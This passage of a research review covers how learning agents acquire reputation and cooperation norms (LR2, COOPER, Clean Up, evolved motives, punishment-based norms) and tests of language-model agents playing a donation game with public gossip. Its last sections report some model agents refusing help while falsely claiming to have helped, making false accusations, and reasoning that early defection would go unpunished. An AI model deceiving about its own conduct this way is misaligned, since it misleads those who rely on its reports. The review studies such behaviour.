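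Each agent also has a second network that learns how to rate. Ren and colleagues train it to give ratings that lead neighbours to treat the agent better later, with a penalty for disagreeing with other raters. The formula they print for the better-treatment goal sums each neighbour's difference from the average, which always comes to zero, so they must have run a different version. A small penalty worked best. Under the strongest temptation they tried, making agreement as important as payoffs worked worst.

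### How well LR2 works

With b = 1.3 and c = 0.3, LR2 agents cooperated 98 per cent of the time, while agents that saw only their neighbours' past moves never cooperated. Cooperation usually dipped early in training, while the ratings were still poor, but clusters of cooperators survived and then spread.

Ren and colleagues also tested agents that could see reputations but learned only from their own payoffs. These agents never cooperated in the same game, where b/c is about 4.3, but they cooperated 95 per cent of the time when the cost of helping was lower (b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, so b/c is 11). So seeing reputations can be enough for agents to learn to cooperate, without any change to the reward for acting, at least when b/c is 11 and the raters have been given a goal of their own.

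The agents learned a fairly simple rule that was roughly image scoring. They gave defectors ratings below 0.1 and cooperators much higher ones. Learning to judge added very little in a slightly harder version of the game, where LR2's learned ratings produced 82 per cent cooperation and a fixed image-scoring rule produced 80 per cent.

In that harder version, cooperation fell from 82 to 35 per cent when a tenth of the agents ignored reputation and cared only about their payoffs, and to zero when three tenths did. When agents had eight neighbours each instead of four, they cooperated only 1 per cent of the time, even though all of them used LR2.

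*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* objects that LR2 penalises well-regarded agents most when others exploit them. In the table above, a cooperator whose neighbour defects loses 0.30 if its reputation is perfect but only 0.18 if its reputation is 0. The agent's actual loss is 0.30, so LR2 reduces the loss for badly regarded agents rather than magnifying it for well-regarded ones. The effect is still backwards, because a better reputation means a larger penalty for cooperating with a defector. This matters most early in training, when many partners defect.

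The objection may not apply to LR2 as people run it. According to Lin and colleagues, the published code by default uses a different formula, which adds four times the agent's reputation to its payoff. Under that formula, a good reputation brings the same bonus whether or not others exploit the agent. The bonus is also large, since an agent earns four from a round of mutual cooperation with all four neighbours. Because the designers have built in the value of a good reputation, cooperation under this version is weak evidence that agents can discover that value from its consequences.

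### Learning to judge from payoffs alone

*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* proposes an alternative method, COOPER, that does not change the reward. Each of ten agents holds a private opinion of every other agent, a number between −1 and 1 that starts at 0. The agents are not told whether a high number is good. Each encounter has three stages.

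1. A gossip module revises the agent's opinions after looking at those of the agents it is connected to in a social network.
2. A policy decides whether to help the partner. It takes into account the agent's opinion of the partner and what others think of the agent itself.
3. An interaction module then revises the agent's opinion of the partner, based on what both of them did in their last two encounters.

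The game's payoffs train all three parts. This is difficult because opinions are useless until the policy responds to them, and the policy gains nothing by responding to useless opinions. COOPER links the two during training by updating the policy with the opinion the agent formed after the encounter instead of the one it held before. The payoffs then adjust how the agent forms opinions as well as how it acts.

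In the main experiments, helping took 0.3 from the helper and gave the partner 0.5. The ratio b/c was about 1.7, a harsher test than Ren and colleagues used. Ten COOPER agents cooperated 73 per cent of the time on a network with a few well-connected hubs. Agents using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, received the same information but had no modules for forming opinions, and they learned to defect.

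Removing the gossip module reduced cooperation considerably, since agents could then learn about others only by meeting them. Cooperation never emerged without the interaction module. Agents still exchanged opinions, but none were based on what anyone had done.

Larger groups cooperated less after the same number of training steps, at 40 per cent among 30 agents and 34 per cent among 60. The designers suspect that news takes too long to cross a larger network. They had also built the agents to share their opinions honestly. When agents could misreport them, cooperation among ten agents fell from 73 to 47 per cent.

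### A strange kind of good name

When every agent was connected to every other, all ten learned a rule that lowered an agent's opinion of its partner by about 1 after the agent helped that partner, and raised it by about 1 after the agent refused. Agents helped partners they rated above −0.3 and refused those they rated below −0.6. We might have expected agents that cooperate nearly three-quarters of the time to think well of those who help.

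Suppose Anna and Ben both follow this rule and start with an opinion of 0 of each other. They help each other in round one, which lowers both opinions to −1. They refuse each other in round two, which brings both opinions back to 0, and in round three they help again. Anna therefore refuses Ben right after he has helped her. This is closer to taking turns than to rewarding a good reputation, because Anna's opinion of Ben changes in response to her own last act rather than his.

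The paper argues that nobody can gain by breaking this rule. If Ben refuses in round one, he gains 0.3 compared with helping, but he loses 0.3 in round two, when the rule requires him to help Anna while she refuses him. But this assumes that Ben goes back to following the rule. If he refuses every time, Anna still helps him every second round, because her opinion of him does not depend on what he does. He averages 0.25 a round, compared with 0.10 if he follows the rule.

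That calculation uses the simplified rule that the paper analyses. The trained agents also observe what their partners do and hear gossip about them, so they might treat a constant refuser worse than Anna treats Ben. But agents at the edges of the hub network learned an equally unfamiliar rule. They sometimes refused a partner after the two had just helped each other, but otherwise they always helped, even if the partner had refused them last time.

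The rate of cooperation is therefore a poor guide to what agents have learned. A researcher who looked only at the 73 per cent rate could easily conclude that the agents had developed something like a human norm.

COOPER agents behaved in a more familiar way in societies that already had sensible rules. In one experiment, the designers put a single COOPER agent among nine others that refused by default but would help anyone with a high enough reputation. Without the newcomer, the nine all refused one another. The newcomer learned to help them until they rated it highly. It rated them more highly in return and shared those ratings, so they began to help each other too. In another experiment, some partners helped everybody regardless of reputation. The COOPER agent helped them slightly less than it helped partners that took reputation into account, as we would expect if its strategy was sensitive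 to reputation.

### Following an act through other agents' opinions

All these learners face the influence attribution problem, because their acts affect their later rewards only through other agents' opinions. Standard algorithms do not model how an act leads to a reward. They try different actions and favour those that tend to precede high rewards. But many other things affect each reward, so the effect of one gift is hard to detect.

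Lin and colleagues instead calculate that contribution. The learner watches how others behave in public and builds a model of each of them. It then works out how a small change in its own behaviour would affect their ratings and decisions, and how those effects would eventually reach the learner itself. Lin and colleagues call the result the reciprocity gradient. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes with another.

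They set b = 2 and c = 1 and illustrate the calculation with three encounters among three untrained agents, here called Anna, Ben and Carla.

1. Anna gives Carla 0.503, and Carla publishes a rating of 0.393 for Anna.
2. Ben reads this rating and gives Anna 0.559, which is worth 1.118 to her. Anna publishes a rating of 0.466 for Ben.
3. Anna reads Ben's rating and gives him 0.500.

Anna's total is −0.503 + 1.118 − 0.500 = 0.115. To see whether she would have done better by giving Carla slightly more, suppose that an extra 0.010 from Anna would have raised Carla's rating of her by 0.008, which would have raised Ben's gift by 0.0072. That increase would have been worth 0.0144 to Anna, more than the 0.010 she gave up, so she should give more. If Carla and Ben had each responded half as strongly, she would have got back only 0.0036 and should give less. Geng and colleagues' condition γqb > c is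 the same comparison, with a discount factor and a probability in place of these two responses.

Anna's rating of Ben also affects her total, because it influences how much she gives him in the third encounter. With more agents and longer episodes, there are too many of these chains to list, but standard software can add them up in a single pass. As a check, Lin and colleagues slightly changed one number in Anna's network and ran the episode again. Her total changed at a rate of 0.0101, compared with the calculated rate of 0.0100.

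### Ninety-nine per cent, with regular partners

The main test gave a learner two partners, with b = 10 and c = 1. One never gave, and the other gave most when both its own reputation and the recipient's were good. The learner therefore had to earn a good reputation and rate the generous partner highly enough to keep it generous. In all 20 runs, it learned to give to partners with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones, and to rate large gifts highly and small ones poorly. On average, it earned 99 per cent of the benchmark payoff for full cooperation.

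Three standard algorithms, including DDPG and TD3, earned between 69 and 80 per cent. In all ten runs of each, the learner again treated everyone the same and also gave every donor the same rating. Lin and colleagues describe this behaviour as close to zero cooperation in one place and as unconditional cooperation in another.

The learner earned 99 per cent only when agents met the same partners repeatedly. When each agent gave to each of the others only once per episode, the condition closest to pure indirect reciprocity, the learner earned 80 per cent. That was still more than the 62 to 69 per cent earned by the standard algorithms, but the learner no longer learned to gossip usefully, because in every run it gave all donors the same rating.

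The learner had only a weak incentive to gossip well, even when partners met repeatedly. The gradient for its ratings was only about 4 per cent as large as the gradient for its gifts, so Lin and colleagues made the rating network learn a hundred times faster to compensate. When partners met only once, the gradient for ratings was five times smaller still. This fits the mathematical models, in which a recipient often gains nothing by reporting accurately.

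A more basic limitation is that only one agent learns, while its partners follow fixed rules. The method can therefore show how a newcomer might learn a society's existing rules, but not how a society could develop them.

The newcomer may not adopt those customs sincerely, either. In a prisoner's dilemma against two partners that used stern judging, mutual cooperation yielded 3 a round and cheating a cooperator yielded 5. The learner averaged 3.62, more than the 3 that an agent concerned for its reputation would have accepted, because it occasionally cheated partners in good standing and got 5 before they lowered its rating.

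### Resetting is not the obstacle

The four methods differ in many ways, but none of them gave agents a reputation that lasted beyond an episode.

| Method | Agents | b/c in a main test | Length of an episode | What the designers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's uncertain shares | 3 | 2 | 20 steps on average | Stakes in others' payoffs, and earlier versions as partners |
| LR2 | 400 | 4.3 | 20 steps | Reputation in the reward, and a separate goal for raters |
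| COOPER | 10 | 1.7 | 50 steps | Modules for forming opinions, and honest sharing |
| Reciprocity gradient | 3 | 10 | At least 6 encounters | Models of partners that already follow fixed rules |

Baker's environment replaced every agent's identity code between episodes, COOPER reset all opinions to 0, and LR2 assigned agents new reputations at random. The agents still learned to respond to reputations, which confirms that resetting doesn't prevent this learning if a bad reputation has time to hurt an agent before the reset. Their networks kept the ability to judge strangers, but not their opinions of particular agents.

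An agent trained on 20-step episodes may learn to protect its reputation for only about 20 steps, because nothing after that affected its training.

### Selfish self-play was not enough

In the main tests of Baker's method, Ren and colleagues' LR2, and COOPER, selfish agents trained together without the methods' additions learned to defect. These additions differ in how much of the solution they supply. LR2 adds the value of a good reputation to the reward. Baker's agents have a direct interest in some of their partners' success, but only during training. COOPER and the reciprocity gradient use the game's ordinary payoffs, but COOPER's agents start with a place to store opinions and an honest way to share them, and Lin and colleagues' learner joins a society whose rules already work.

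The closest thing to an exception is Ren and colleagues' test with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 11, where agents that learned to act only from their own payoffs cooperated 95 per cent of the time. Chiva Gil's selfish Q-learners also came to cooperate, but a central system assigned their reputations. Selfish learners can apparently learn to cooperate when the benefit-to-cost ratio is high or when reputations are assigned for them. Claim 4 therefore needs a qualification, because giving agents the opportunity to form reputations does not ensure that they will.

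Humans may not have started from pure selfishness either. In evolutionary terms, a relative's success counts partly as one's own, and people in a small group may be unsure how closely they are related. This closely resembles Baker's matrix of random, uncertain shares. Kinship might have made people responsive to how others behaved, and reputation could then have sustained cooperation among non-relatives. Baker was not testing this idea, but his agents kept cooperating after he removed their shares.

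## Learning agents and human groups in shared virtual worlds

In the donation game, helping takes a single choice. But a villager who helps clear a shared irrigation ditch has to walk there, dig for an hour and leave her own field untended, and her reputation depends on who happens to see her digging. Researchers can give learning agents a similar problem by placing them in a simple video game, where they must learn to move about before they can learn to help. People can play the same game, so researchers can compare them directly with the agents.

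### A river and an orchard

Clean Up, one of the games in the Melting Pot collection, puts five players on a grid with an orchard and a river. Players score points by eating apples. As pollution builds up in the river, apples grow more and more slowly until they stop growing. Any player can clean the river, but only by leaving the orchard, and everyone can eat the apples that grow as a result. Players can also fine one another, which takes a few points from the player who does it and many more from the target.

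Researchers at DeepMind had 120 people play this game and trained artificial agents to play it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) first reported the results. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported the same data with a revised interpretation.

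The human players' results show why players are tempted to leave the cleaning to others. The researchers counted players as cleaners if they cleaned for at least 76 of the 2,000 steps in an episode.

| Who cleans | Apples eaten, on average |
|---|---|
| All five players | 372 by each player |
| Four players | 466 by the player who does not clean |
| One player | 150 by the cleaner |
| Nobody | 110 by each player |

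If the other four clean, a player does better by staying in the orchard. But a lone cleaner ate more than players in groups where nobody cleaned, so Clean Up is more forgiving than a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who understands the game has a selfish reason to clean if nobody else will. (These averages come from ordinary play. The researchers did not assign anyone to clean, so differences in skill may account for part of the gaps.)

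### Identifiable and anonymous players

The 120 people played in 24 fixed groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which players were identifiable and seven in which they were anonymous, each lasting about two minutes. Half the groups started with the identifiable episodes. In those episodes, every player had a different colour, and on-screen bars showed how much each player had cleaned recently. In anonymous episodes, the other four players all looked the same, and each person saw only their own bar.

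The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition. Each agent had its own neural network and played with four others drawn at random, for the equivalent of about 100,000 episodes. The researchers then stopped the training and tested the agents in 24 groups of five, as they had tested the people.

| Average per group and episode | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
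|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Group's total score | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Turn-taking, from 0 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Being identifiable raised people's cleaning by 18 per cent and their scores by 25 per cent. For the agents, the increases were 41 and 78 per cent. People's scores can't be compared with agents' scores, because people played a version with longer episodes and faster-growing apples.

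People in this game still cleaned 85 per cent as much when anonymous, so Hughes and colleagues overstate at least the human result when they write that anonymity "destroys" cooperation. The table of apples suggests that even a selfish player may prefer cleaning the river to letting the orchard die, which could be one reason people kept cleaning.

It is also unclear why people cleaned more when identifiable. They reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 1.8 when anonymous. But the bars also showed them whether anyone else was cleaning, which could help a group share the work even if nobody cared about their reputation. Identifiable players might also have feared fines or hoped that others would clean in return. Hughes and colleagues do not claim that reputation must explain the human result.

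### Taking turns

A group can divide the cleaning by place, with each player cleaning one stretch of the river, or by time, with players taking turns. The researchers concluded that both people and agents took turns. Both overlapped more in the river when players were identifiable, which is evidence against a division by place.

Their turn-taking score for each visit to the river depends on how many visits other players have made since that player's last one. A visit scores 0 if there have been none, 0.25 if there has been one, and so on up to 1 for four or more. The group's score is the average, which ranges from 0 when one player makes every visit to 1 when all five rotate in strict order.

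However, five players who visited equally often in random order would score about 0.59. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, so their visits were more orderly than that, but the people's scores of 0.58 and 0.62 are both close to chance. The score also depends on how many players share the work. If only four of the five ever cleaned, again in random order, it would be about 0.51. The small rise among people could therefore mean that more of them cleaned, without any rotation. Groups with higher scores did earn more, but that would be true under either explanation.

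Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than territories. A player in the orchard can see a cleaner come back from the river shortly before the apples become scarce, so she can learn to treat that return as a cue to go to the river herself. To discover territories by chance, several players would each have to stay in a separate part of the river long enough to find out that the arrangement works.

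### The agents' reward

Ordinary reinforcement learners usually fail at Clean Up. These agents succeeded because the researchers added an intrinsic reward to the points they got from the game:

total reward = game points − α × (shortfall below the group's average) − β × (excess above the group's average)

The shortfall and the excess both refer to cleaning. Each agent has a cleaning score, which rises by 1 for every step in which the agent cleans and otherwise shrinks by 3 per cent a step. An act of cleaning loses half its effect on the score after about 23 steps, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. An agent's score can't be both below and above the group's average at once, so at most one of the two penalties applies at any time. The researchers varied α and β slightly between agents, averaging about 2.71 and 0.18.

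Suppose the five agents have cleaning scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the average is 3. Anna, with a score of 1, is 2 below the average and loses 2.71 × 2 = 5.42. Ben, with a score of 5, is 2 above it and loses 0.18 × 2 = 0.36. If each of them eats an apple, worth 1 point, Anna's total reward for that step is −4.42 and Ben's is 0.64. An agent below the average therefore loses about 15 times as much as one the same distance above it.

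The ratio matters more than the absolute sizes, which are inconsistent with the rest of the paper. The agents' reported cleaning implies an average cleaning score of nearly 3. An agent that never cleaned would then lose nearly 8 points a step under the printed formula, or almost 8,000 in an episode, while earning about 120 from apples. But Hughes and colleagues report that the intrinsic reward was small compared with the game's points by the end of training. They presumably scaled the cleaning scores in a way the formula omits.

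The formula rewards agents for keeping up with the others, whatever the others do, and neither term rewards cleaning as such. If nobody cleans, everyone is exactly average and nobody loses anything. Hughes and colleagues think the formula's main effect comes early in training. Agents exploring at random sometimes clean the river, the penalty pushes the rest towards doing the same, and the agents then learn that a clean river means more apples.

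### What anonymity means for an agent

A person who is anonymous in Clean Up knows that the others cannot tell who is shirking. Anonymity for an agent reduces what it knows about the others, without changing what they know about it. In the 2021 description, an agent received no new information about cleaning by others more than nine squares away. In the 2025 description, the researchers added a lot of noise to the information.

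Suppose Anna is in the orchard while the other four scrub the far end of the river. If she gets no news of them, her estimate of the average drifts towards zero. She then has no shortfall, so she can keep eating without penalty. The similar results for agents and people could therefore have different causes. The agents may have cleaned less because they did not know what others were doing, and the people because their own actions were hidden from the group.

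This also weakens one of the arguments for the model. In earlier work, some members of the same team had made agents cooperate in Clean Up by giving them other built-in motives, such as a dislike of unequal rewards or a tendency to match how helpful others are. Hughes and colleagues argue that these motives could not explain the effect of anonymity because they do not depend on players' identities. But their own formula uses only the group's average, which doesn't depend on identities either. An agent that dislikes inequality might well also cooperate less if its view of other players' rewards were blurred.

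### What the designers put in

The researchers wrote a concern for reputation into the agents' reward, so the agents did not acquire it by living among others who judged them. It counts as a concern rather than a strategy only because it was built in this way. The formula deducts 5.42 points from Anna directly, even if nobody thinks badly of her or treats her worse.

Hughes and colleagues also supplied the standard of good conduct. From the start of training, the agents received a measurement of cleaning but no comparable measurement of other behavior, such as how politely anyone moved out of the way. The researchers acknowledge this as a limitation. The agents did not have to learn, as a child does, which behaviors affect reputation.

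The agents had the added motive in both conditions, so the comparison cannot show whether recognisable companions would have led them to develop it. The study shows that agents with such a motive behave somewhat as people do, which is useful for modelling people. It does not test Claim 4, that adding reputational pressure to training would produce the trait, because the researchers added the trait directly.

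### Evolving the motive

Designers can use a process like natural selection to find the motive instead of writing it by hand. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tried this with Clean Up and a second game, Harvest, in which apples stop growing back if players pick too many at once. Agents changed their behavior through learning, while a slower process of selection changed what they found rewarding.

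Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a very small reward network, which added an intrinsic reward to the points from the game. The reward network's inputs were how much each of the five players had recently earned. Depending on its weights, it could make other players' success rewarding, unpleasant or irrelevant to the agent.

1. Draw five agents from a population of 50 and let them play an episode of 1,000 steps.
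2. Train each agent's policy on its total reward, which is its points from the game plus whatever its reward network adds.
3. Calculate fitness from the game's points alone. Intrinsic reward doesn't count, so a network cannot succeed just by making its owner easy to please.
4. From time to time, replace networks that have low fitness with slightly altered copies of those that have high fitness.

Wang and colleagues varied how they formed the groups and whose points counted towards a reward network's fitness.

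| Reward network | How groups formed | Result in Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| None | At random | Total score of about 0 |
| None | Cleaners with cleaners | No better |
| One per agent, judged by that agent's points | At random | No better |
| One per agent, judged by that agent's points | Cleaners with cleaners | High scores |
| One shared by all five, judged by the group's points | At random | High scores |

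The human results show why selection on individual fitness fails to favor cleaning in random groups. When all five players cleaned, each ate 372 apples, but a player who left the cleaning to the other four ate 466. If selection compares individuals who meet at random, a reward network that makes a player clean will therefore lose to one that doesn't. If all five players share the same network, none can exploit the others, and selection compares whole groups. A network that makes everyone clean then wins, because each player eats 372 apples, compared with 110 when nobody cleans.

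Agents with the shared networks did about as well as agents given a hand-designed dislike of inequality. The best networks in Clean Up were simple and rewarded agents for other players' success. The best networks in Harvest were more complicated, perhaps because agents there also had reason to stop others from taking too much.

### A reputation that only selection could see

Hughes and colleagues summarise this work as showing that altruistic motives evolve when group members' fitness is linked but not when it is individual. The fourth row of the table is an exception, because caring about others evolved there even though each agent's fitness depended only on its own points. It evolved because the researchers ranked agents by how much they had cleaned in their last episode and grouped those with similar ranks.

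Wang and colleagues describe this ranking as an honest signal of cooperativeness. It also works much like a reputation, since an agent's conduct in one episode determines which agents it is grouped with in the next. The designers keep the record and choose the partners, so the agents don't need to judge one another or gossip, but selfish agents still end up together, with no apples to collect.

A learner cannot discover that bad conduct leads to bad company, because it gets credit only for rewards within the episode and the bad company comes in later episodes. That is presumably why ranking made no difference when agents had no reward networks. Selection could respond to the link because an agent's fitness was a running average over roughly its last thousand episodes, long enough for its conduct to affect its average company. The evolved reward network then gave the learner an immediate reward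 for conduct that would otherwise have helped it only in later episodes.

This fits the suggestion that selection gave humans something closer to a reward than to a policy. It also gives a more specific reason why claim 1 might be true even if ordinary training cannot reproduce the result. The consequences of a bad reputation may come too late for a learner to learn from them, but not too late to affect selection. A developer could imitate selection by keeping records across episodes and selecting among reward functions, which is a bigger change than adding reputations to a training environment.

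The agents evolved an interest in other players' earnings. They could not have evolved a concern for reputation, because their reward networks had no information about what other agents thought of them. The agents also knew exactly how much everyone had earned, which people rarely know. Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise, deception and players who remain identifiable across episodes. An experiment closer to the human case would give the reward networks information about each agent's standing with the others, let agents choose their partners, and test whether selection on individual fitness makes good standing rewarding.

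### Learning what the group punishes

The designers of the Clean Up agents also gave them the knowledge that cleaning counts. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents instead had to work that out by watching whom the group punished.

They used two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, a Melting Pot game, groups do best by growing berries of mostly one colour. In a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, apples grow only if players concentrate on cleaning one kind. In both games, players can punish one another by zapping, and a player's colour shows what work it did last, or turns grey if it has been eating instead.

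When one agent is close enough to zap another, zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these decisions, including what the deciding agent could see at the time. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to gossip that quickly spreads news of an offence through a community. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a separate network that predicts whether the group would zap someone in a given situation.

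An agent then gets an intrinsic reward for punishing as the group does. In the berry game, a zap that agrees with the agent's classifier earns 0.2 and one that disagrees loses 0.4. Suppose Anna is near a grey player and her classifier gives a 70 per cent probability that the group would disapprove of the player. Because this is above one half, she gains 0.2 by zapping. At 30 per cent, she would lose 0.4. Not zapping earns nothing in either case.

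The designers therefore gave the agents a motive to join in the group's punishments, but no list of offences and no motive to obey. The agents learned to comply because offenders got zapped. The result is closer to a norm in the ordinary sense than the donation game's assessment rules are, since the group enforces it and nobody told the agents what to classify as wrong.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the Clean Up variant 10 times. With the classifier, the most common berry colour took up more than half of the bushes on average, and groups earned more than ordinary learners in both games, even after subtracting losses from being punished. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in Clean Up, so the gain must have come from a change in whom they zapped.

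In a further test in the Clean Up variant, agents that learned only from the punishments they saw for themselves did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as when every punishment was public. In another, the classifiers kept learning throughout training, and the groups' earnings rose sharply and then fell again. The researchers therefore froze the classifiers after a set number of steps in the main experiments. They are not sure why this was necessary, but one possibility is that once agents stop committing an offence, the classifiers get no more examples of it and stop classifying it as wrong.

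### Practising on pointless rules

If norms fade when nobody breaks them, a community might benefit from extra rules to enforce. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that apparently pointless rules can help a group by teaching agents how to enforce and comply with norms in general.

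An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), describes the game. Agents gather berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it reduces the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so learning which one was responsible is very hard.

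A taboo can solve this problem, because punishment comes sooner than the poison's effects. The paper compares the taboo to a custom among some Latin American groups of adding ash to maize as it cooks. Ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a serious disease, though the cooks generally explain the custom only as tradition.

The researchers trained separate populations under three sets of rules. In the first, nothing was forbidden. In the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see but it could not. In the third, eating a harmless berry had the same effect. Any agent could fire a punishing beam, losing 20 points itself and taking 35 from the target. If the target was marked, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared.

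These payoffs make enforcement hard to learn. An agent that is unsure whether its target is marked gains 15 points if it is right and loses 20 if it is wrong, so it should fire only if it is right more than 57 per cent of the time. It also has to find, aim at and hit the target. Until enough agents can do this, the others have little reason to obey. Skipping a forbidden berry gives up 4 points, which is worthwhile only if eating it carries more than about a one in nine chance of losing 35.

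The taboo on the poisonous berry made agents better off. Adding the taboo on the harmless one helped them learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and improved their results in the middle stages of learning. If all 24 colours were equally common, an agent that ate at random would break a taboo with one berry in 24 under the first taboo alone, and with one in 12 under both. The second taboo would therefore give everyone twice as much practice at spotting and punishing offenders, which takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate.

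The environment decided what was forbidden and marked the offenders, so the agents did not have to agree on a rule or spread news of who had broken it, as a community must. It also rewarded them for punishing offenders. The researchers compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official declared the law and private individuals enforced it, but Icelanders were not automatically rewarded for each offender they caught. Among the Ju/'hoansi, people who criticised others were sometimes worse off for doing so. The agents learned a strategy for collecting 15 points, and the experiment gives no evidence that they would have enforced the rule without that reward.

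### Harmful norms

The environment marked agents in the same way whether they broke the important rule or the pointless one, and punishing either offence earned 15 points. Agents would have had the same incentive to punish if the environment had marked those that refused the poisonous berry. A population could then have learned to enforce a rule that made everyone worse off, and extra pointless rules might have helped it learn faster.

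Vinitsky and colleagues observed a milder case. In their berry game, eight agents got 2 points for each red berry, the other eight got 2 for each green berry, and any other berry was worth 1. No agent preferred blue, but some groups settled on it. If agents happened to plant a lot of blue early in training and punished those who did not plant, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and agents that planted another colour then risked punishment. If each of the 16 agents eats one berry, a red or green field yields 24 points and a blue field only 16, so these groups gave up a third of the points they could have earned from the same harvest.

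Agents that learn to punish whatever others already punish can establish a norm in a group that had none, but the same process can trap the group in a bad one. A rule's benefit or harm affects the agents only through the rewards they earn. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They see this as an advantage for modelling human societies, which have many such norms, but it would be a serious drawback in agents that people have to rely on.

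Hughes and colleagues suggest combining learned norms with competition between groups, so that groups with bad norms die out. This should remove the blue fields, since a group that planted red or green would get more reward. But selecting groups by their total reward would not make their norms fair. In a red field, the eight agents that prefer green get half as much reward from each berry as the others do, and if they plant green instead, the rest of the group will punish them.

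## Tests of language-model agents

The agents in those games started out knowing nothing about people, whereas language models learn from human writing before any other training. Even so, claim 3 predicts that they will lack the traits that reputational pressure produces if their later training doesn't include that pressure. Researchers have tested how language models treat one another when news of their conduct spreads, how well they learn an unfamiliar community's rules, and what they do after a teammate gets away with cheating.

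### Nine agents and a public log

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* has the most thorough test of reputation. Nine agents, all running the same language model, play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. A game has 36 rounds with one pair in each, and every agent is the donor in four of its eight meetings. Each pair meets only once, so agents can't repay each other directly. Each round has four steps.

1. The donor reads the rules, its own history and a log of public messages, and decides whether to help.
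2. The recipient sees the decision, chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a short message about the donor.
3. The message goes into the log, where every agent can read it for the rest of the game.
4. Both agents write a reflection on how to do better, which stays in their private memory.

The researchers tested eight models this way and compared them with agents that played without messages. In some games they told the agents that play would stop after round 36, and in others that it would continue indefinitely. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. The discount factor γ is 0.99 except in the last column.

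| Model | No gossip, endless game | Gossip, endless game | Gossip, known end | Gossip, endless game, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
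| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |

Gossip increased cooperation in all eight models when they believed the game was endless, which is the only one of these four situations in which selfish players could sustain cooperation. The researchers class the top four as chat models and the bottom four as reasoning models. They conclude that reasoning models cooperate only when it benefits them, while chat models may cooperate even when it doesn't.

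The pattern is real but has exceptions. Kimi-K2 helped about half the time at γ = 0.1, when helping could not bring it a net benefit. Among the chat models, only GPT-4o Mini helped freely in every situation. The cleanest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning switched on and off, because the model is otherwise the same. The two versions behaved almost identically except at γ = 0.1, where the one without reasoning helped 27 per cent of the time.

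GPT-4o Mini helped in the donation game even when it had nothing to gain, which might suggest something like concern for others' welfare. It was much less generous in a market that the same researchers built, with six sellers and six buyers. A seller could save 1 by supplying a low-quality product, and buyers could post public reviews. GPT-4o Mini's sellers never chose high quality without reviews and chose it only 13 per cent of the time with them. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o Mini's buyers nearly always bought the standard product, for which better quality is worth no more to the buyer than it costs the seller. Perhaps the model was responding to the word "cooperate" in the donation game more than to anyone's welfare.

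Reviews worked far better on DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning. High quality among its sellers rose from 11 to 99 per cent, and its buyers then chose the more expensive customised product 95 per cent of the time, up from 8. Gossip did not always help. In an investment game, one player sends money, which is tripled, and the other decides how much to return. Gemini and Kimi-K2 agents invested nothing in this game, even with gossip.

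### Cheats and false reports

To see whether gossip could protect a community, the researchers added an agent that never helped and never sent messages. The others helped it less as it met more of them and complaints about it accumulated. In a harder test, two agents refused to help anyone, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents compared the messages with their own experience and so still earned more than the two conspirators.

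Some ordinary agents also sent false messages. A Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor that had helped. These could have been mistakes, since neither message brought its sender any obvious benefit.

Deliberate lying was easier to identify when donors could publish accounts of their own actions. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning always helped and always told the truth. Qwen stopped helping altogether and told the truth about it only 36 per cent of the time. LLaMA helped in 15 per cent of rounds and was truthful in 15 per cent, which is consistent with always claiming to have helped.

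A model can apparently understand what a reputation is and still manage its own poorly. One Qwen agent explained that nobody had a history yet in round one, so refusing would go unpunished. It then refused and claimed to have cooperated, though it expected the recipient to contradict it. This was wrong, and it was also a poor strategy because the log was permanent.

Another test shows how much the models depended on what they had learned from human writing. When the researchers replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0, without saying what the digits meant, cooperation among o4-mini agents fell to 20 per cent. It returned to 99 per cent when the researchers explained that 1 meant approval and 0 was a warning. Anastassacos and colleagues' Q-learners had the same difficulty agreeing which label meant "good". Agents that gossip in English avoid this problem because they already know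 what praise and criticism mean, and the researchers acknowledge that this knowledge may partly explain the cooperation they observed.

### How much the researchers told the agents

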